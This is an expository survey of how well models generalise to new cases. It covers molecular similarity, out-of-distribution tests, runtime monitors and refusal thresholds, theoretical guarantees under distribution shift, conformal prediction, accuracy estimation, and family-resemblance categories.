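The Tanimoto coefficient is a version of Tversky's ratio model that gives features unique to either molecule the same weight as shared ones. For example, if the features are unbroken carbon chains of different lengths, pentane, with five carbon atoms in a row, has chains of lengths one to five, and hexane has chains of lengths one to six. They share five of the six features found in either molecule, so their similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83.

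Long exposure to hexane can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, because the body turns it into a compound called 2,5-hexanedione. Pentane has one carbon atom too few to form this compound and is not known to cause the damage. Drug researchers call a similar jump in effect between molecules an activity cliff. Blopig's *Some thoughts on molecular similarity* describes activity cliffs as structurally similar molecules binding very differently to the same protein.

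In *Do structurally similar molecules have similar biological activity?*, Martin, Kofron and Traphagen (2002) used follow-up data from 115 large screening experiments to measure how often similar molecules share an effect. A molecule with a similarity of 0.85 or more to an active one had only a 30 per cent chance of being active itself. Chemists choosing a varied set of molecules to test often used the same threshold to reject molecules as redundant with ones they had already chosen.

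That was still better than choosing molecules at random, so the similarity was informative. Martin and colleagues think the figure was low partly because the fingerprints had defects, and partly because similar molecules do not always interact with a protein in the same way, which better fingerprints could not fix.

Molecules can also share an effect without looking alike. According to *Beyond Tanimoto*, 60 per cent of pairs that bind strongly to the same protein have a similarity below 0.3, and 25 per cent are below 0.2. These figures use a different fingerprint from Martin's, so the two sets are not directly comparable. *Rapid Identification of Potential Drug Candidates from Multi-Million Compounds’ Repositories* calls the 0.85 threshold "mythical" and reports that many experts reject any universal cutoff, because the right one varies by target.

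Comparing two substances may require looking at what happens to them in the body. The insecticide parathion differs from paraoxon by one atom, with sulphur where paraoxon has oxygen. Paraoxon strongly blocks acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need, while pure parathion hardly affects it in a test tube. But the liver converts parathion into paraoxon, so both are dangerous to swallow. *A Workflow to Investigate Exposure and Pharmacokinetic Influences* describes a search for inactive chemicals that closely resembled 30 known blockers of this enzyme, and for chemicals that the body turns into active ones.

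European regulators therefore require more than structural similarity. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, allows read-across in place of some tests. Under the European Chemicals Agency's 2017 assessment framework, a company has to explain why a particular property should carry over, for example because the body turns both substances into the same compound. It also has to support this explanation with evidence and consider whether structural differences or impurities could change the result.

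The explanation, unlike the fingerprint, identifies which similarities matter for a particular effect. But like Norton's local facts, it is available only where somebody already knows how a substance causes harm.

### New elements that are familiar to the model

A chemical difference that looks large to people may also be small for a model. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of models on groups of materials left out of the training data, such as all those containing a certain element. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements.

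The measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. In one database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85 per cent of the tests that removed one element. A simpler method based on decision trees did so on 68 per cent. The main failures involved nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

This success depended on how the models represented the elements. ALIGNN describes each atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so a missing element's properties can lie between those of elements that the model trained on. A language model in the study treated each element's symbol as a separate token. It did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model in most tests with a missing element.

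Li and colleagues then checked whether the test materials were outside the training data in the models' own representations. They compressed the representations to two dimensions, measured how dense the training cases were around each test case, and set a minimum density.

| Materials removed from training | Share of them inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Any element in the fifth period | 93% |
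| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Earlier researchers had presented large models' success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues consider it interpolation, because 92 per cent of these materials were inside the training domain. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 for the few materials inside the domain and close to 0 for those outside.

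Like earlier compressed representations, the two-dimensional map may distort distances, and Li and colleagues chose the minimum density themselves. But they also checked the map against actual errors, which is better evidence than the map alone. Errors were lower on average in densely covered regions, although density did not perfectly predict the error for individual materials.

When Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free materials in the training data from 10,000 to a million, the model's average error on materials with hydrogen rose fivefold, as it increasingly overestimated their formation energies. Its error on materials like those in training kept falling, so a developer who checked only those materials would have concluded that the model was improving.

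*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance on data like their training data does not always have a strong positive correlation with their performance on out-of-distribution data. It therefore recommends that developers choosing a model for drug research test candidates under conditions close to their intended use.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

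A runtime monitor applies a limit automatically by rejecting some of a model's answers while the model is in use. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they reject, whether or not the inputs are out of distribution. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. A perfect monitor would accept only the inputs in this scope, and all of them.

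One advantage of setting the limit by whether the model's answers are correct is that nobody has to decide where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9. It is unclear which of these sets should count as out-of-distribution, but anyone with the labels can tell which answers are wrong.

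The test used three collections of small images. Each had nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets: three with new categories, three with changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with adversarial changes. With two networks for each collection, this made 54 scenarios. Because the source of every image was known, the test could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it would miss.

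Even when the out-of-distribution images showed new categories, the perfect detector of such images missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most scenarios, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed more errors when the images changed in other ways, and it also rejected many correct answers on altered images.

The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses depends on how common new inputs are. Suppose a network is 93 per cent accurate on 10,000 familiar images and necessarily wrong about 10,000 images of new categories. A perfect OOD detector stops the 10,000 errors on new categories but misses the 700 on familiar images, which are about 7 per cent of all errors. If only 1,000 images show new categories, the 700 missed errors are 41 per cent of the total. A perfect OOD detector could therefore miss a large share of the errors in ordinary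 use, where new categories may be rare.

The choice of measure also changed the ranking of six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training cases' features and rejects inputs outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of it by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified.

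This is a convincing standard for evaluation, but developers can count errors only on cases with known answers. A good result therefore applies only to the kinds of input they tested, and they still have to judge whether future inputs will be similar.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different test for a system that helps aircraft land. A monitor checks whether the model's internal representation contains the features the model has been shown to rely on, and rejects the answer if they are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch answers with no proper basis, including ones that happen to be correct. But if the model relies on the wrong features, finding them doesn't show that the answer is sound.

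### Errors caught and cases refused

Every monitor can catch more errors by refusing more cases. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrong answer costs C and a refusal costs R, answering a case with error probability p has an expected cost of pC, so it is better to refuse when

$$p>\frac{R}{C}.$$

If missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as sending a slide to a pathologist, the slide should go to a pathologist whenever the model's chance of missing a tumour exceeds 1 per cent. This rule requires a reliable estimate of that chance for the new case. Most unfamiliarity scores are not probabilities of error, and the relation between score and error may change when the inputs do.

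In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose a monitor's threshold when developers know what change to expect and when they don't. They tested 24 combinations of image set, network and monitor against nine threats, including new categories, blurred images and adversarial attacks. They tuned each threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone or adding examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

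They first chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of errors refused):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor refused every case in the test. This can happen when errors are very common in the tuning data. If 90 per cent of the answers are wrong, refusing every case gives a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so F1 is about 0.95.

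Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers before calculating F1. The second used the g-mean, which is the square root of recall times specificity (the share of correct answers accepted) and is zero for a monitor that refuses everything. Balanced F1 produced more cautious monitors that caught more errors, while the g-mean led to fewer unnecessary refusals.

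Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat the network would later face. Adding the eight other threats instead did not work as well. The network correctly classified some of those images even though they differed greatly from the training data, and misclassified others that looked almost normal, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped more. For developers who don't know what to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean. They note that developers with examples of a coming threat would normally add them to the model's training data.

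## What can be proved about accuracy on new cases

A threshold tuned on known threats may fail on an unknown one, so users might prefer a proof that a model will be accurate on new cases. Such proofs exist, but each assumes something about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and the training data can't confirm the assumption.

### Answers on which every hypothesis agrees

Suppose insects in a test survive 1, 2 and 3 milligrams of an insecticide and die at 5, 6 and 7. The researchers assume that every dose at or above some threshold kills and every smaller dose does not. The results are consistent with any threshold above 3 and up to 5 milligrams. All of these thresholds predict death at 100 milligrams, so if the assumption is correct, the prediction is too. At 4 milligrams, a threshold of 3.5 predicts death and one of 4.5 predicts survival. Under this assumption, the outcome is therefore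 certain at a dose 93 milligrams from the nearest training case but uncertain at a dose only 1 milligram away.

The hypotheses that fit all the training data make up the version space, and the inputs on which they all give the same answer make up the agreement region. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes the agreement region as the largest region where a learner can be sure of the correct answer. Outside it, two hypotheses that fit the data give different answers, and either could be true.

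Now suppose the same numbers come from a vitamin, with animals ill on up to 3 milligrams a day and healthy on 5 to 7. Too much of a vitamin can also cause illness, so the researchers should assume a healthy range with a lower and an upper limit. An upper limit of 50 milligrams fits the data as well as one of 200, so they can no longer be certain whether an animal on 100 milligrams would be healthy.

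| Hypotheses allowed | 4 mg | 6.5 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | open | settled | settled |
| One range | open | settled | open |
| Every function | open | open | open |

The last row repeats the no-free-lunch result. The distances are the same in every row, so the guarantee comes from the choice of hypotheses, not from distance. That choice is based here on what people know about poisons and vitamins. If the true function is not among the hypotheses, the guarantee does not apply.

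Balcan and colleagues extend the guarantee to inputs that somebody has altered. The result can look odd. In the insecticide example, the guarantee allows a larger error far from the data than close to it. If the scales show 100 milligrams, the prediction of death is right as long as the reading is off by less than 95 milligrams, because the true dose is then above 5. If they show 6 milligrams, the reading has to be off by less than 1.

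A learner that answers only in the agreement region can end up answering almost nothing. Suppose at most one ticket in a lottery of a million wins, and a learner has seen 1,000 losing tickets. Any unseen ticket could be the winner, so the hypotheses disagree about each one and the learner refuses to classify any of them, even though answering "loses" every time would be wrong at most once. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, note that this can happen even when the distribution has not changed.

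They put a price on refusing instead. An error costs 1 and a refusal costs a smaller amount α. Their method takes a batch of unlabelled new cases and chooses the refusals that minimise the average cost under the worst hypothesis in the version space. For 100 different lottery tickets and α = 0.1, refusing them all costs 0.1 per ticket, while answering "loses" every time costs at most 0.01. With n labelled old cases and n unlabelled new ones, the expected cost is at most

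$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}+\frac{2v\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

The first factor after α is the total variation distance between P, the distribution of old inputs, and Q, the distribution of new inputs. It runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold makes a smaller dose deadly and a larger one harmless. If a tenth of the new cases come from a region missing from the old data, and the rest are distributed like the old cases, the distance is 0.1. With α = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.003 = 0.023. The learner doesn't need information about where the missing region is, but the proof assumes covariate shift and that the true function is one of the hypotheses.

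### A bound on the error after a change of source

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that does not require any hypothesis to be exactly right. For every hypothesis h in a class H,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda .$$

The first term is the error rate of h on the old distribution, which a held-out test set can estimate. The second compares the old and new inputs. For any two hypotheses in H, we can ask how often they disagree on old inputs and how often on new ones, and half of d is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. Estimating it takes only unlabelled inputs. The third term is the best joint error,

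$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h')+\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\big),$$

which is small if a single hypothesis does well on both distributions.

Let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a new case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. The error of h on new cases is therefore at most its error on old cases plus d/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on old and new cases.

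The bound can be far higher than the actual error rate. If all the new insecticide doses are 100 milligrams, thresholds of 99 and 101 disagree about every new dose and none of the old ones, so half of d is 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 per cent, although every threshold that fits the data is right about the new doses. Later versions compare the other hypotheses only with the chosen one. For a chosen threshold of 4.5, this reduces the term to 0.5, because a threshold of 101 also disagrees with it about the old doses of 5, 6 and 7.

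λ is the more serious difficulty because it depends on the correct answers for new cases. Suppose a model is perfect on one hospital's records, and a second hospital's records have exactly the same distribution of inputs. If the second hospital records diagnoses in the same way, λ is 0. If it has swapped the codes for "ill" and "healthy", any hypothesis that is right about an old case is wrong about its new counterpart, and λ is 1. The labelled old data and the unlabelled new data are identical in both scenarios, so it is impossible to determine from them which scenario holds.

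Under covariate shift, λ is 0 if H contains the true function. But covariate shift is itself a claim about the new answers. A common way to tighten the bound is to reweight the old cases until they resemble the new ones. Stavropoulos (2026) warns in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this shrinks the second term but can raise λ by any amount without anyone noticing.

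### Certifying a model on a new set of inputs

All known ways of computing the distance between old and new inputs take exponential time, even for simple hypotheses. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing it by letting the learner decline the whole task. The learner receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. It either rejects the new set or accepts it and outputs a classifier, and it has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

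- soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε;
- completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

A learner that always rejected would be sound, and the second condition excludes it. Neither condition restricts the new inputs in any way.

For the insecticide, a learner can count how many new doses lie between 3 and 5 milligrams. If 10 out of 1,000 do, any threshold that fits the data is wrong about at most 1 per cent of the new doses, and the learner accepts them. If 400 do, it rejects them. Klivans and colleagues use the same idea for classifiers that add up weighted features and compare the total with zero. If the total can be compared with any number, the region where classifiers that fit the training data disagree can become so large that the method needs exponentially many training cases.

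Their more general algorithm works with moments, which are averages of powers and products of the features. It calculates the moments of the new inputs up to some degree and rejects if any differ much from those of the old distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old labels and classifies new cases by the polynomial's sign.

To see why matching moments help, take one feature x and two straight lines that differ by a + bx. Their average squared difference is

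$$a^2+2ab\,\mathbb{E}[x]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

If the new inputs have the same mean and mean square as the old ones, the average squared gap between any two lines is the same on both. The same holds for polynomials of higher degree if enough moments match. The true classifier jumps between two values and is not a polynomial, so the proof also needs two polynomials, one never above the classifier and one never below it at any possible input, with a small average squared gap between them on the old inputs. The matching moments keep that gap small on the new inputs, so both polynomials stay close to the classifier there on average.

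With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments to check up to degree four. The test is also stricter than it needs to be. It would reject a set of insecticide doses that were all near 100 milligrams, so a rejection does not show that the model is wrong. For some kinds of hypothesis, no fast algorithm exists. One such kind is monotone functions, in which switching a yes-or-no feature on never changes the answer from yes to no. With d features, ordinary learning of these functions takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their two guarantees needs time exponential in d.

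Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, the running time grows only polynomially, provided the old inputs are bounded and satisfy a technical condition on their spread. For a broader class of deeper networks, the bound on running time is exponential in k√k, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer. With 100 units, k√k is 1,000, so the bound is of little use for the networks people use in practice. The researchers wanted to assume nothing about the new distribution, but they proved that some limit on the size of its correct answers is necessary, because a few extremely rare cases with enormous values could otherwise make the average squared error arbitrarily large.

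Such a certificate has several limits. When no hypothesis fits both distributions perfectly, the certified error becomes a multiple of λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ. At the hospital with swapped codes, the inputs pass every test but the classifier is always wrong. The certificate also bounds only the average error over the new distribution, so the model may still fail on a small group within it. It requires a sample of new inputs, which someone with a single strange case does not have.

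The guarantees can be loose even if nothing has changed. Suppose the best hypothesis gets 5 per cent of both old and new cases wrong. Then λ is 10 per cent, and the usual guarantee, λ plus the best error on old cases, is 15 per cent. Stavropoulos lowers this to 10 per cent with a different condition on the classifier. Its disagreement with any hypothesis on the new inputs must not exceed that hypothesis's error on the old cases by more than ε. Researchers can check this condition without new labels.

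Users often want to refuse individual cases rather than a whole set. In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a standard for this called PQ learning. The learner outputs a classifier and a selector that accepts or refuses each case. The share of new cases that the selector accepts and the classifier gets wrong must be small, and so must the share of old cases that the selector refuses. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that without the second requirement, the selector could meet the first by refusing everything. PQ learning sets no limit on refusals of new cases, so the selector could refuse all of them if they are different enough from the old ones.

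Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing single cases is about as hard as rejecting a whole set if we assume nothing about the old distribution, although it sounds much harder. When a learner rejects a set, it has in effect detected some difference between old and new inputs. Their method uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions, then repeats the process within each region. It stops when every region either passes the test or contains almost only old or almost only new inputs, and it refuses cases in the regions with almost only new inputs. It follows that, even for weighted sums of features, a fast algorithm for either task is unlikely without assumptions about the old data.

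With such assumptions, fast algorithms exist. The guarantee that Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain for single cases is the sharpest so far, but mislabelled or unpredictable cases weaken it quickly. If λ is 2 per cent, split evenly between old and new cases, and the best hypothesis is wrong about 1 per cent of old cases, a selector that refuses up to 10 per cent of old cases gets a bound of

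$$0.01+\frac{0.01+0.01}{0.10}=0.21,$$

plus ε. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues found simple examples in which either the error or the refusal rate has to be of the order of the square root of the old cases' share of λ.

### Whether a detector can be learned at all

These guarantees use a sample of new inputs, but a detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually has to learn from in-distribution (ID) cases alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when that is possible. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class as the training set grows, for every permitted pair of ID and OOD distributions.

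If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice of detectors. The two normal distributions from the discussion of density models show why. Suppose the ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and the OOD inputs follow either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1). The best detector has an AUROC of 0.921 in each case, but one ranks inputs from low to high and the other from high to low. The average of any detector's two AUROCs equals its AUROC against an even mixture of the two OOD distributions, which can't exceed 0.855. So every detector falls at least 0.066 short of the best in one of the two cases. More training data can't help, because the training data come from N(0, 1) in both cases.

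This impossibility arises because the distributions overlap, so the same input could be ID or OOD. But Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for distributions that do not overlap. It applies if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, if at least one detector in the class would reject any given input, and if there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size typically meet these conditions. The theorem does not apply when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it strictly is for digital images. But in that case, with a single familiar category, detection can be learned only if the class contains almost every possible function.

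Other positive results are more useful. One applies when only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly the best on both the ID inputs and every OOD distribution that could accompany them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) get further in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition of "learnable". Uniform learnability requires that a number of training cases fixed in advance be enough for every permitted pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the learner keep collecting cases for as long as the distribution at hand requires, provided it eventually stops.

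If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, a learner can accept whatever lies within τ of a training case and never accept an OOD input. But no fixed number of training cases guarantees that it will accept most ID inputs. For example, if it has 1,000 training cases and the ID inputs form 100,000 equally common clusters far apart from one another, it will reject at least 99 per cent of ID inputs. A learner that can keep collecting cases will eventually reach nearly all the clusters. If the ID inputs all lie in a region of known size, a fixed number of cases is enough, because only a limited number of separate clusters can fit in the region.

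| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD do not overlap | No | No |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one density changes at a limited, known rate | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, ID region convex | No, with two or more features | No |
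| The same, and the ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's answers for all distributions that satisfy each assumption. They also disprove Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough when some detector in the class makes no mistakes.

For convex regions, the detector accepts a new case if it lies in the convex hull of the training cases. This method fails if nearly all in-distribution inputs lie on a circle, because a polygon with its corners on the circle meets the circle only at those corners. That failure cannot happen if the inputs have a probability density. Even then, the detector may need a very large number of training cases when there are many features, because convex hulls fill high-dimensional shapes slowly.

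Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data satisfy assumptions like these. This is plausible for detecting stones among almonds. But someone still has to know τ for the chosen features, and a set of ID cases doesn't provide it.

### Ranges that allow for covariate shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a range of answers instead of one. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and we record its errors on 100 labelled patients not used in training. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, the model's error on that patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 errors. There is therefore at least a 90 per cent chance that the new error is no larger than the 91st smallest recorded error, so the range is the prediction plus or minus that amount. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model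 is, but a less accurate model gives wider ranges.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to covariate shift. They give each recorded case a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so cases that are more common in the new population count for more. If R_i is the error on recorded case i, the range for a new case x is the prediction plus or minus the smallest r for which

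$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\le r} w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)\Big).$$

Here 1 − α is the required coverage, the share of new cases whose correct answer falls within the range.

Suppose 80 of the 100 recorded patients are under 60, with errors of at most 5 units, and the other 20 have errors of 6, 7, 8, ..., 25. People under 60 made up 80 per cent of the old population but make up only 20 per cent of the new one. Without weights, the range is plus or minus the 91st smallest error, which is 16 and covers only 11 of the 20 older patients. Coverage in the new population would be about 64 per cent instead of 90. With weights, each younger patient counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each older one 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a new older patient, the weights add up to 20 + 80 + 4 = 104, and 90 per cent of that is 93.6. The younger patients' weights add up to 20, so we need 19 of the older ones to reach 93.6,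 and the range becomes plus or minus 24.

If there were only ten recorded patients, eight younger and two older, the younger patients would contribute 2 to the total weight, the older patients 8, and the new patient 4, making 14. The recorded patients would supply only 10 of the 12.6 needed, so no finite range would be wide enough. An unlimited range is reasonable when there is so little relevant data.

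The guarantee holds only on average over the new population. A new younger patient gets a range of plus or minus 23, although the errors on younger patients never exceeded 5, and other groups may get ranges that are too narrow. The weights must also be known. Researchers can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but then the guarantee holds only approximately. A kind of case that never occurred in the old data has no finite weight. Reweighting the inputs also does not correct for changes in the right answers for given inputs.

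### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Many developers have no usable guarantee and rely on regularities found by experiment. *Accuracy on the Line*, the 2021 study with its own split of the CAMELYON slides, compared many models on old and new test sets. For several changes of source, including new photographs of everyday objects and satellite images from later years, models with higher accuracy on the old test set were also more accurate on the new one. The points lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the axes,

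$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b,$$

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The pattern was much more precise than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would lead anyone to expect.

Finding a and b this way requires labelled new cases. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues reported that when accuracy follows such a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows a line with nearly the same a and b. Agreement is the share of inputs to which two networks give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90 per cent of old images and 75 per cent of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95 and 84 per cent, respectively. The line through these two points has a ≈ 0.88 and b ≈ −0.45, so a network with 92 per cent accuracy on old images should have about 78 per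 cent accuracy on new ones.

There is no proof that the two lines must coincide, and Baek and colleagues found that the pattern appeared to hold only for neural networks. The pattern would fail for networks that had all learned the snow shortcut, since they would agree about huskies in snow and all be wrong.

Accuracy on new cases does not always rise linearly with accuracy on old ones. *Accuracy on the Line* found a much weaker relation for the CAMELYON slides and for some artificial distortions of small photographs. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets, including CAMELYON, where models that did better on old cases did worse on new ones. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models they compared. In 2024 Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation.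 The materials model described earlier behaved similarly as it was trained on more hydrogen-free data.

Another method uses the model's confidence. Saurabh Garg and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold so that the share of old test cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them. They then estimate accuracy on new cases as the share of those cases above the same threshold. This did well on many image benchmarks, but it depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. The small network that was as confident about dogs as about real trucks would get a high estimate on a set of dogs. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this type can work without assumptions about the shift. The hospital with swapped codes illustrates why, since any method that uses only unlabelled new cases has to give the same estimate whether or not the codes are swapped.

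Labelling a small random sample of the new cases gives an estimate of their accuracy without such assumptions. With 100 labelled cases and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within 8 points of the truth. At the hospital with swapped codes, a handful of labels would reveal the problem.

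## Judging similarity without a defining list of features

Labelling a sample of new cases is a good test of a model only if the people labelling them can tell which cases belong in the category. Sometimes they can use a definition. For example, a triangle is a closed flat figure with exactly three straight sides. These features are essential, meaning that each is necessary and together they are sufficient. Most people could not list essential features for "game", "furniture" or "negligence", yet they regularly apply these words to new cases. The question is whether a judge, human or machine, can do this reliably without knowing any essential features, or when none exist.

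A category can have defining features that nobody knows yet. Goldsmiths used colour, weight and softness to tell gold from other metals for thousands of years before anyone knew that every gold atom has 79 protons. These properties were good guides because they depend on the atoms. The category "game" may have no defining features to discover. Failing to define a word shows that people can't list its defining features, but it is much weaker evidence that there are none.

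A defining list of features would not remove the need for judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that even people who think of morality as a set of principles need judgement to tell whether a principle applies to a particular case.

### Games, furniture and strings of letters

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games and ball games have in common, and found no feature common to all of them. One game resembles a second in some ways, and the second resembles a third in different ways. He called this a family resemblance. Four things with the features AB, BC, CD and DE have a family resemblance, because each shares a feature with the next but all four have no feature in common.

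Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for this structure in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 members of each, ranging from typical to doubtful. For furniture, these included chairs and telephones. Each of 400 students listed the attributes of six items, with 90 seconds for each. Two judges then removed clear mistakes and filled in obvious omissions. In four of the categories, exactly one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. The shared attribute for fruit, "you eat it", also applies to other foods, such as bread.

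Rosch and Mervis scored each item by counting how many of the 20 members of its category had each of its attributes, then adding up the counts. Items with higher scores tended to be those that other people had rated as more typical. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

Typical members of a category also have much more in common with each other than atypical members do. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, and the five least typical shared 2. For fruit, the figures were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis think this is why people often insist that all members of a category have many features in common, even when they can't name one that every member has. When people hear the word "fruit", they think of apples and oranges, which are alike.

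This is good evidence that people don't carry a list of essential features in their heads for such categories. It is weaker evidence that no list exists, because it depends on what students can write down in 90 seconds. Rosch and Mervis also accept that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes. Differences in typicality don't rule out a definition either. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. Rosch and Mervis's result also depends on how broad the category is. For pictures of narrower categories, such as chairs and cars, people listed many more attributes that all the members shared.

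In everyday categories nobody can control which features go together, so Rosch and Mervis also taught people artificial ones made of letters. One of them had these six members:

| String | Family resemblance score |
|---|---|
| JXPHM | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 19 |
| PHMQB | 21 |
| HMQBL | 21 |
| MQBLF | 19 |
| QBLFS | 15 |

J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. No letter occurs in all six strings, and the first and last strings have no letter in common. People learned to tell the strings from a second category made of different letters. The letters within each string were in random order, and each person had a different set with the same structure. People made an average of 2.8 errors on the two central strings while learning, and 5.5 on the two outermost. Even after practice, they took 692 milliseconds to classify the outermost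 strings and 560 to classify the central ones. When every string in a category had the same score, there were no significant differences.

So people can learn a category whose members have no feature in common. Such a category can still have a short, exact rule. All six strings contain M or Q, and no string in the second category contains either, so "contains M or Q" separates the two categories perfectly, although neither letter is in all six strings.

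The experiment also doesn't measure how well people extend such a category to new strings, because Rosch and Mervis tested them only on the training strings. A seventh string might have been easy or hard to classify, depending on the other categories as well as this one. In a further experiment, Rosch and Mervis contrasted a category whose strings all had equal scores with one that used some of the same letters. People made 7.1 errors on the strings that shared the fewest letters with the other category and 12.6 on those that shared the most.

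### Causes that keep features together

Family resemblance describes how the known members of a category are related, but gives no reason to expect a new member to have the features nobody has checked. From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd offered such a reason for many natural kinds, arguing that they are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. His main example was biological species. A tiger can be white or have three legs, and perhaps no visible trait is essential to tigers, but common descent and interbreeding keep most of the traits together in most tigers. Someone who recognises a tiger by a few of these traits can therefore expect the rest.

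If Boyd is right, a judge can be reliable without a list wherever such a mechanism operates. The mechanism is a better basis for trust than resemblance alone because it also suggests which cases need care. A new case that the mechanism did not produce may have the familiar features without the others that usually accompany them.

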